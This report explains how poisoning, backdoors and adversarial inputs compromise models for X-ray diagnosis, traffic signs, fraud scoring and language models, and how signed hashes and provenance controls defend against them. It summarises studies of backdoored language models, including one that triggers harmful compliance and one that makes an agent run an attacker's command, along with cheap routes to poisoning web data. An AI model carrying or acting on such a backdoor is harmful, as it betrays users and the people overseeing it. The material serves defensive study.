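# Protecting machine-learning models and their training data against manipulation in medicine, transport and finance

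## How models are trained and where they can be manipulated

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write it. The resulting program is called a model. Hospitals use models to look for disease in scans, carmakers use them to recognise objects on the road, and banks use them to pick out suspicious payments. An attacker who can change the examples a model learns from can change its rule. An attacker who can study the finished model can often craft an input that it gets wrong. Researchers call the study of these attacks, and of defences against them, adversarial machine learning.

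Three systems illustrate the problem. A chest X-ray classifier takes an image and gives a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia. A traffic-sign recogniser finds and identifies signs in images from a car's camera. A card-fraud scorer takes the details of a payment (amount, merchant, time, place) and returns a score that the bank uses to decide whether to approve the payment, refuse it or hold it for review.

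### From records to parameters

Training starts from a set of records. In the usual arrangement each record has an input, such as an X-ray, and a label with the right answer, such as "pneumonia". The model is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. A second function, the loss, measures how far the model's answer on a record lies from the label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the task of training as

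$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $F_\Theta$ is the model with parameters $\Theta$, $x_i$ and $z_i$ are the input and label of record $i$, $S$ is the number of records and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the total loss. Nobody can usually find the exact minimum for a neural network, so the computer takes a batch of records, makes a small change to the parameters calculated to lower the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) trained a small X-ray classifier with ten passes over 4,708 images in batches of 64, or about 740 adjustments.

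The developer then measures accuracy on labelled records kept out of training and, if the result is good enough, uses the model on new, unlabelled inputs. The sum above has no term for where a record came from or whether its label has been falsified, so a planted record affects the parameters in the same way as a genuine one.

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, is trained in several stages. In pretraining, developers feed it enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the loss measures how badly it predicts the next word or piece of a word. Nobody has to label the text, because the word that actually comes next serves as the label. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically good answers that people wrote, and often also people's judgements of which answer is better. Many applications add retrieval, in which software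 fetches documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, but it gives attackers another way to manipulate the model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. An instruction hidden in a fetched document can therefore take effect as if the user had typed it. Different organisations often carry out different stages, so a hospital or bank that adapts a language model inherits the results of the earlier stages, including any manipulation.

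### Where someone can interfere

To train the X-ray classifier, the hospital first collects images from its scanners through an image archive. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list people whose normal jobs give them access at this stage, including radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators. In one of the paper's eight hypothetical scenarios, an insider uses the archive to make a pneumonia detector miss the disease in one group of patients.

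Labels are added next, often from a different source than the data. *CheXpert* (2019) describes a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 kinds of observation. Software extracted those labels from the radiologists' written reports, so someone who could edit the reports or the software could change the labels without altering the images. The images and labels are then stored, sometimes in several copies, and anyone with write access to a copy can change it after the people who collected the data have checked it.

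Besides data, training uses code, settings and random numbers, any of which an attacker might tamper with. It may also involve an outside company. Gu and colleagues wrote about users who send their data to a cloud service and get model parameters back. *BAPLe* (2024) describes a medical version, in which a hospital sends a few samples to a service provider and asks for a prompt tuned to its task, for use with a large pretrained medical model. A malicious provider could return a prompt that works well but contains a hidden flaw.

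A trained model is a file that someone can replace or edit number by number. Once the model is running, someone can also manipulate its inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that changing one pixel produced wrong diagnoses in nearly every type of medical image dataset tested.

The last stage is feedback, when inputs the model received in use become training data. A hospital, for example, may retrain its model on recent cases and on radiologists' corrections. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that attackers can poison any classifier that its operators retrain on data gathered in use. The real incidents have also happened at this stage. Vassilev and colleagues describe three: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016; mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's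 spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples that attackers submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case the attackers relied on the operator to keep updating the model with whatever data came in.

The other two systems have the same seven points, though how easily an attacker reaches each one varies from field to field.

| Point of interference | Chest X-ray classifier | Traffic-sign recogniser | Card-fraud scorer |
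|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Images from scanners and the hospital archive | Photographs from cameras on cars | Past payments, some of them made by thieves |
| Labels | Findings taken from written reports | Sign names and outlines that annotators add | Customers' disputes and investigators' verdicts |
| Stored files | Archive copies and research datasets | Downloaded public datasets | Transaction tables |
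| Training process | Outside firm that tunes the model | Cloud service that trains the network | Vendor's or bank's own training code |
| Finished model | File installed in the hospital | Pretrained network from a public site | File on the payment server |
| Inputs | An X-ray with changed pixels | A sticker on a real sign | A theft shaped to look like ordinary shopping |
| Feedback | Radiologists' corrections | Images that cars send back | Recent payments and their outcomes |

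Some manipulation requires little or no breaking into systems. For example, a thief who makes card payments creates records that the bank may later use to train its fraud scorer.

### Poisoning, backdoors and altered inputs

Data poisoning means adding, changing or removing training records so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want the model to perform badly overall or to be wrong about a few chosen cases. Controlling the labels makes poisoning easier but is not required. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the inputs, and someone else labels them.

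A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input. An X-ray classifier with a backdoor might work normally except that a small white square in the corner makes it report healthy lungs. Poisoning is the best-known way to plant a backdoor. A dishonest supplier can also plant one by altering the training code or setting the parameters directly, in which case searching the training data will not reveal it.

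An altered input, or adversarial example, is an input changed on purpose so that a finished model gets it wrong, even if nobody tampered with the training. Such an attack can be hard to tell from a backdoor from outside, since a sticker on a stop sign could be either. Without a backdoor, the attacker has to compute a pattern that exploits the model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker who planted a backdoor could choose the sticker in advance, even something as ordinary as a yellow Post-it note. The remedies also differ, because a defender can try to remove a backdoor from the model, while altered inputs exploit the way the model handles inputs in general.

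The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by what they violate. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as when a fraud-detection model approves one gang's purchases. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting reliable service. If poisoning makes the model flag so many honest payments that the bank switches it off, that is an availability attack, even though the computers are still running. The same method can cause either failure, so a defender has to know which would do the most harm. For generative systems such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means attempts to get around the limits a developer sets on outputs.

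NIST's remaining category is privacy compromise, which includes copying a model through repeated queries and recovering personal data from its training set. These attacks have their own defences and are outside the scope of this report, except that an attacker who has a copy of a model can use it to prepare more effective altered inputs.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004. They call it a misconception, found in many papers, that the field began with neural networks around 2014. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied linear spam filters, which add up a score for each feature of a message. They showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past the filter while keeping the message readable.

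In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned the training data of SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, assuming that an organisation regularly retrains it on incoming mail. They sent messages containing an entire English dictionary. Users would correctly mark these as spam, and retraining would then raise the spam score of ordinary words, so the filter would begin to mistake legitimate mail for spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter was useless to most people. That figure makes the attack look a little more efficient than it was, because the attack messages were huge. At 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the legitimate mail combined.

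*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how an attacker can calculate which record to plant in the training data. A support vector machine separates two classes by drawing a boundary with the widest possible margin between them. The attack copies a genuine record, flips its label, and then repeatedly computes and makes the small change that would most increase the model's errors after retraining. On pairs of handwritten digits, adding one such record to 100 genuine ones raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs shown, far more than adding a randomly mislabelled record did. However, 100 records is a very small training set, and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, which they admit is generally unrealistic.

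The next year brought the finding that made the subject famous. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within their legal range. For every network and image they tried, the researchers found a change that fooled the network but that a person could hardly see. Even when random noise made digits barely readable to people, about half were still classified correctly, while the small calculated changes fooled the model they were made for every time. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, with the share of altered digits that still caused an error ranging from 2% to 87% between different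 models. Later work developed this result into the transfer attack, which is built against one model and used against another.

In 2017 Gu and colleagues combined attacks on training with attacks on inputs. They planted a weakness in a model during training, then triggered it with a mark on the input. They called the compromised model a BadNet.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who does not trust the supplier and accepts the model only if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out images. For their main experiment they used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of training images with a small picture pasted on the sign, labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits, and trained a standard recogniser on the mixture. They did this with three different pictures.

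| Model | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The model with the flower trigger scored slightly better than the unmanipulated model. When shown a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, the model with the yellow-square trigger labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

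None of the images in the customer's test carry the trigger, so the model's handling of marked signs doesn't affect its measured accuracy. The attacker wants the model to read ordinary signs correctly and marked signs wrongly, and a large network can learn both with little conflict. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign models that became active only when the trigger was present. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains that training error doesn't reveal the poisoning either, because the model fits the poisoned records along with the clean ones.

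An attack on X-ray images gave much the same result as the one on traffic signs. Tamang put a white square of three by three pixels on 1% of the training images and relabelled them. Clean accuracy averaged 86.9% over five runs, against 86.6% with no poisoning, and the attack success rate was 98.9%. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than clinical X-rays. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, average clean accuracy fell to 75.6% and varied widely between runs, so an attacker who poisons too many images may well be detected.

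Accuracy tests catch poisoning that damages a model's overall performance. They are less reliable at catching damage to a narrow group of inputs, even when there is no trigger, because, as *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* observes, an attack on stop signs alone affects only a small part of the test set. Measuring accuracy separately for each class helps. It would also have given testers reason to question the bomb model, whose accuracy on speed-limit signs dropped by 12 points, but it would not have revealed the bomb.

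Retraining a downloaded model on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs, kept its early layers and retrained the rest on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as a user of a public model might. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, but only 61.6% accurate when the trigger was present. For a network derived from a clean US model, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. A user who compared the two networks only on ordinary photographs would have chosen the one with the backdoor.

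## Working out who could manipulate the system and with how much effort

A hospital can't watch all seven points of interference with equal care, so it has to decide which attackers to plan for. A threat model records that decision in writing. Writing one involves working out who would gain from manipulating the model, then what they could change, what they know, and how much effort and money the attack would take.

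The assessment starts with motive because it determines which errors matter. A card thief wants a few payments approved and loses the advantage if the bank notices that its fraud-scoring model has got worse. Someone who objects to companies training models on pictures from the web may want the model to fail in public. Both might plant records in the training data in the same way, but an overall accuracy test would be far more likely to detect the protester's attack.

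For the second step, the defender notes which of the seven points of interference each attacker can reach, and whether they can change labels as well as inputs. For the third, it is safer to overestimate what attackers know than to underestimate it, since suppliers disclose information and many datasets are public. For the fourth, the defender estimates how much money and time an attack would take and how likely the attacker is to get caught. The table applies the four steps to some plausible attackers in the three running cases.

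| System and attacker | Gain | What they can change | What they know | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier: hospital insider | Revenge, or a bribe | Archived images, and the reports that supply labels | Where the files are and who checks them | No money, but their job and possibly prosecution |
| X-ray classifier: outside firm that tunes it | Payment from a third party | Training code, settings and parameters | Everything about the model, less about the hospital's tests | Little effort, but loss of business if exposed |
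| Traffic-sign recogniser: protester | Publicity | Pictures on public websites | Which public datasets exist, but not the carmaker's own data | Web hosting and time, with no control over who downloads the pictures |
| Card-fraud scorer: fraud gang | Money from approved thefts | Their own payments, and so some future training records | Which payments the bank approved or refused | A purchase or a stolen card for each attempt |

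Checking every image in its archive would not protect the hospital from the firm that tunes the model. The size of an attack also affects attackers differently. An insider with write access can alter a thousand images about as easily as ten, especially with a script, while the gang pays for each record it creates. The number of planted records an attack needs therefore matters much more when the attacker is an outsider.

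### How many documents a backdoor needs

Most of the measurements come from language models, which developers train on text that almost anyone can publish. Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker must plant as a share of the training text, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, which they measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). If an attacker always needed 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million planted tokens, and large models would be fairly safe because of their size.

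Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

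Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers tested this by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed at every size when only 100 were used.

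The planted documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the share works out as

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20 \times 13\ \text{billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text. The attack worked in both cases, even though the share differed by a factor of more than 20.

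Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They then fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

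These results don't establish 250 as a general threshold. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is far fewer than the leading models have. Anthropic, which took part in the work, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. When the researchers continued training the language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive later fine-tuning. The experiments used only text, so they don't show how many poisoned X-rays an attack would need.

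Planting a harder behaviour seems to take far more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary, clean data. The backdoor survived when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 20% of test prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the figure dropped to 1.4%. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues had used to break a model three times the size.

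### Medical misinformation without a trigger

An attacker may not need a backdoor if false statements in the training text are enough to make a model repeat them. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. About 4.5% of its documents mentioned one of the 60 medical topics the researchers chose, according to TechSpot.

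Researchers had GPT-3.5, a commercial chatbot model, write articles that gave harmful medical advice in the style of real research. Generating 50,000 articles cost under $100. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on text in which 0.5% or 1% came from these false articles. Reviewers then read hundreds of passages from the poisoned models and from clean ones to see how many could harm a patient. The poisoned models produced harmful passages more often, including on medical subjects that the false articles hadn't covered.

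The researchers then lowered the dose. The smallest dose that still produced a statistically significant increase in harmful content was 0.001% of training tokens, in a model with 4 billion parameters. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the paper as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. The effect is small compared with that of a backdoor that works nearly every time, but the attack needs no trigger, so any patient who asks about vaccines might get a harmful answer.

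Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on standard sets of medical questions, including MedQA, which comes from professional licensing exams, and PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. A model can pick the right answers on a multiple-choice exam and still write dangerous advice when asked an open question.

Three common remedies also failed to significantly reduce the harmful output. Alber and colleagues told a poisoned model to keep to the best evidence, supplied it with relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a finished chatbot.

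What did help was checking the output against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked pairs of concepts. The check works in three stages:

1. A language model breaks an answer into statements with three parts, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease.
2. A second model matches each part to the nearest entry in a graph of 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relations.
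3. If the graph has no such relation, the software flags the answer as possibly harmful. For a negative statement, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the verdict.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The second figure depends heavily on the test set. Together with the overall accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 70% of the test passages were harmful and that the check also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. In a hospital where most answers are harmless, most of its alarms would be false. The check also can't recognise a correct statement that is missing from the graph, such as a new treatment.

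### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

The two attacks look different depending on whether one compares shares or counts.

| | Souly and colleagues, smallest model | Souly and colleagues, largest model | Alber and colleagues, vaccine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion | 4 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion | About 100 billion |
| Planted documents | 250 | 250 | 2,000 |
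| Planted tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 | About 1 million |
| Share of training tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | 0.001% |
| Effect | Gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish after a trigger | 4.8% more harmful content |

The vaccine attack poisoned a share of the training data between those of the two backdoors, but it took eight times as many documents as either. A defender who recorded only percentages would conclude that the 13-billion-parameter model was over 20 times easier to poison than the smallest one, although both backdoors took the attacker the same amount of work.

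Assuming that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter model LLaMA 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of articles regardless of the size of the training set, 2,000 would be enough. Nobody has tested this, and misinformation may behave differently from a backdoor, because a larger training set contains more genuine text about vaccines that contradicts the false articles, while no clean document contradicts an invented trigger phrase.

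A model's overall quality does depend on the share of its training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss in quality followed $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ are fitted values that varied with model size and the length of training. But for a fixed amount of random corruption, adding clean text lowers $\varepsilon$ and so reduces the damage.

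For backdoors, the 2026 evidence mostly suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, however much clean data there was. The clean examples helped to hide the attack. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

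Clean data can create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. They fine-tuned the network on these and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network read only 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

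In the first training set, every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 carried the patch, so the network could fit the false labels by using either the shape of the digit or the patch. With ordinary images included, it could no longer rely on the shape. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a language model with 8 billion parameters. The 5,000 poisoned examples were lists of numbers for a user called Michael, written by another model that had been instructed to answer in German. When trained on these examples alone, the language model never answered Michael in German. When 100,000 similar lists for other users were added, it did so 72% of the time. When the researchers added general instruction data instead, the rate was 0%.

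They offer a simple regression model as an explanation. The fraction of the hidden behaviour that the trained model picks up is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$ measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for how strongly training resists tying the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, and stays at 0.03 if the clean examples are unrelated.

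These were small models, and the language-model results come only from fine-tuning. Once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, more clean data also weakened the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which dilution helped too. For example, an attack on human preference data failed when the poisoned share was below about 5%. So a defender can't count on adding clean data to remove a backdoor, and should write down the number of records an attacker could plant as well as their share. Training a test model only on suspicious records isn't a safe check either, since they may do harm only when mixed with good data.

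### Getting planted records into public data

An outsider also has to get the records into the training set. Anthropic argues that this limits attackers more than the number of documents does, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to guarantee that malicious examples end up in a training dataset. The first uses expired domain names. To save storage and avoid copyright trouble, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domain names expire after the list is published, and anyone who buys one can choose which pictures later users receive with the original captions.

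In 2023 an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year by buying lapsed domains that the dataset linked to. To test the possible damage, researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. The researchers also bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and returned an error message to every visitor. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

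The second method uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even after volunteers undo it on the site. Carlini and colleagues reported both weaknesses to the people responsible. Publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of each file, lets users detect changed pictures, and six of the ten datasets adopted this remedy.

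Posting comments on web pages is a less certain way to get poisoned text into training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed simulated comments through the steps that turn web pages into training text. Of 181,857 pages from a public web archive, 3.4% had comments. Software kept 71.9% of the planted comments when it extracted the text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance that a page picked at random would carry a planted comment into the training text. Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 poisoned documents.

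Most of those attempts would be on pages that don't accept comments. If the attacker skipped those pages, the same figures give about 6,300 comments. However, the planted comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poison than the long documents Souly and colleagues used. Fine-tuning also weakened the comments' effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of training tokens poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap was 2.6 points.

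### What real attackers have done

All the evidence in this section so far comes from laboratories or simulations. Carlini and colleagues also looked for real cases of their first attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had new owners and altered pictures. They found a single match in one dataset, a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements. In the other, LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the domains with altered pictures and found nothing malicious. As of 2023, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

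That is weak evidence of safety, because the search covered two datasets and one method, and the victims of a successful backdoor may never discover it. Criminals already have the necessary skills, since they regularly buy lapsed domains to spread malware or steal data, and they flood comment sections with spam.

The attacks documented in the NIST taxonomy, on the chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, are too few to estimate how often such attacks happen, but they show which ones people have found worth the effort. Anyone could send data to these systems, so nobody in these cases bought a domain or bribed an insider. Spammers had a financial motive, while Tay's users seem mostly to have enjoyed the result.

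Of the three running cases, the card-fraud scorer is closest to that pattern. Thieves already reach it through their own payments, and they earn money when it fails, so a bank should treat poisoning through feedback as likely. An insider or a dishonest supplier is less likely to attack the X-ray classifier, but could do serious harm with very few records. The hospital has to plan for such an attack mainly because of the harm a missed diagnosis would do to patients.

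## Controlling the source of training data and model files

An insider who alters a stored X-ray label succeeds only if nobody notices the change before the next training run. The hospital can't remove write access from everyone who needs it, but it can make any later change to a file visible. The procedure for doing this has seven steps and is the same for images, payment records and finished models.

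1. List every source of data, and every model or program that came from outside.
2. For each source, record who can add, change or delete files.
3. Fix a version, so that training uses a named, frozen copy and not whatever is in the folder that day.
4. Compute a cryptographic hash of every file in that version.
5. Have a named person sign the list of hashes.
6. Check the signature and the hashes just before each use, and stop if anything doesn't match.
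7. Record every addition, change and check in a log that people can add to but not edit.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a hash of 64 characters, which begins with 6b86b273 for a file containing only the character 1 and with 5feceb66 for a file containing only 0.

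A stored hash does not protect against someone who can replace both the file and the hash, but a digital signature can. The signer's software creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but only the holder of the private key can make a valid signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a free signing framework, signs the short hash instead of the file itself, which keeps signing practical for models of many gigabytes.

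Private keys can leak, and a thief can then sign malicious files in the owner's name. Sigstore reduces this risk by tying signatures to a login. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs with it. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, where the account's owner can spot signatures they didn't make.

An append-only log can itself use hashes. Each entry $m_t$ gets a value computed from the entry and the value before it:

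$$e_t = H(e_{t-1} \,\|\, m_t)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. If someone edits an old entry, every later value changes. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the values, so the hospital should regularly copy the latest value to a place the log's administrators can't reach.

### How one changed label stops a training run

Suppose the hospital has 5,000 X-rays for its pneumonia classifier and keeps each label in a separate file containing 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia. When the data manager approves the dataset, software hashes all 10,000 files and lists each file's location and hash in a manifest. It then hashes the manifest to produce a single hash for the whole dataset, and the data manager signs that hash.

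On Wednesday a technician with write access changes the label of X-ray 2817 from 1 to 0. On Friday the training program runs its checks before loading any data:

1. It checks the data manager's signature on the stored manifest. The signature is valid, because nobody has touched the manifest.
2. It builds a new manifest from the files on disk and hashes it. The result differs from the signed hash.
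3. It compares the two manifests line by line. They agree on 9,999 files, but the hash for label 2817 was 6b86b273… and is now 5feceb66….
4. It stops and reports the file's location.

No accuracy test would have picked up one wrong label in 5,000. The technician could try to hide the change by updating the manifest too, but then the signature check would fail. To get past the signature check, the technician would need the data manager's private key, or the ability to edit the training program so that it skips the check or accepts a different public key. The hospital should therefore keep the private key off the machines that hold the data, and nobody who can edit the data should also be able to edit the training code. Someone could also change a file after the check but before the program reads it. For models, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI),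 recommends that users verify files immediately before loading them into memory.

Legitimate corrections also stop a dataset from matching its signed manifest. When a radiologist corrects a label, the hospital has to issue a new version of the dataset with a new signed manifest, and someone has to do this before every retraining. A bank can't sign a new dataset after each card payment, but it could sign each day's records as a batch.

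### What the security agencies recommend

Most of this procedure appears in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies list ten general practices. Three are to use reliable sources and record changes in a signed, append-only log; to verify stored and transmitted data with hashes; and to have whoever revises the data sign the revisions. The other seven are trusted computing environments, access controls, encryption, certified storage, privacy protection, secure deletion and repeated risk assessments. The agencies advise aborting a training run and auditing the whole database if the database fails its certificate check at the start of the run.

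They also give advice on data from the web, which would matter to a carmaker that downloads pictures of traffic signs:

- For datasets that consist of web addresses, the publisher should attach a hash to each item, as some already do, and download the items again from time to time to look for changes. Users should discard any download that doesn't match.
- For sites such as Wikipedia, where the agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of the content, the people making snapshots should randomise the order of pages or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them.
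- Freshly crawled pages have no trusted original to hash. A developer could accept a picture and caption only if they appear together on many sites. Organisations that can't vet such data shouldn't use it.

They also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned samples, provided the poisoned samples are few. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues show that a defender can't count on this.

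In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) released an expanded version of an earlier publication on AI supply chains, with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (the NSA, but not CISA). The text, available from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, covers models, software, hardware and outside services. It mainly supplements the 2025 document, to which it refers readers for data security. The agencies recommend holding outside data on an isolated system until it has passed tests, and keeping a register of approved model versions. They also cite the 2025 document as confirmation that attackers are already poisoning training data, but that document's sections on poisoning describe methods and costs without naming an incident, so the citation adds little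 to the handful of known cases.

### Why opening a model file can run code

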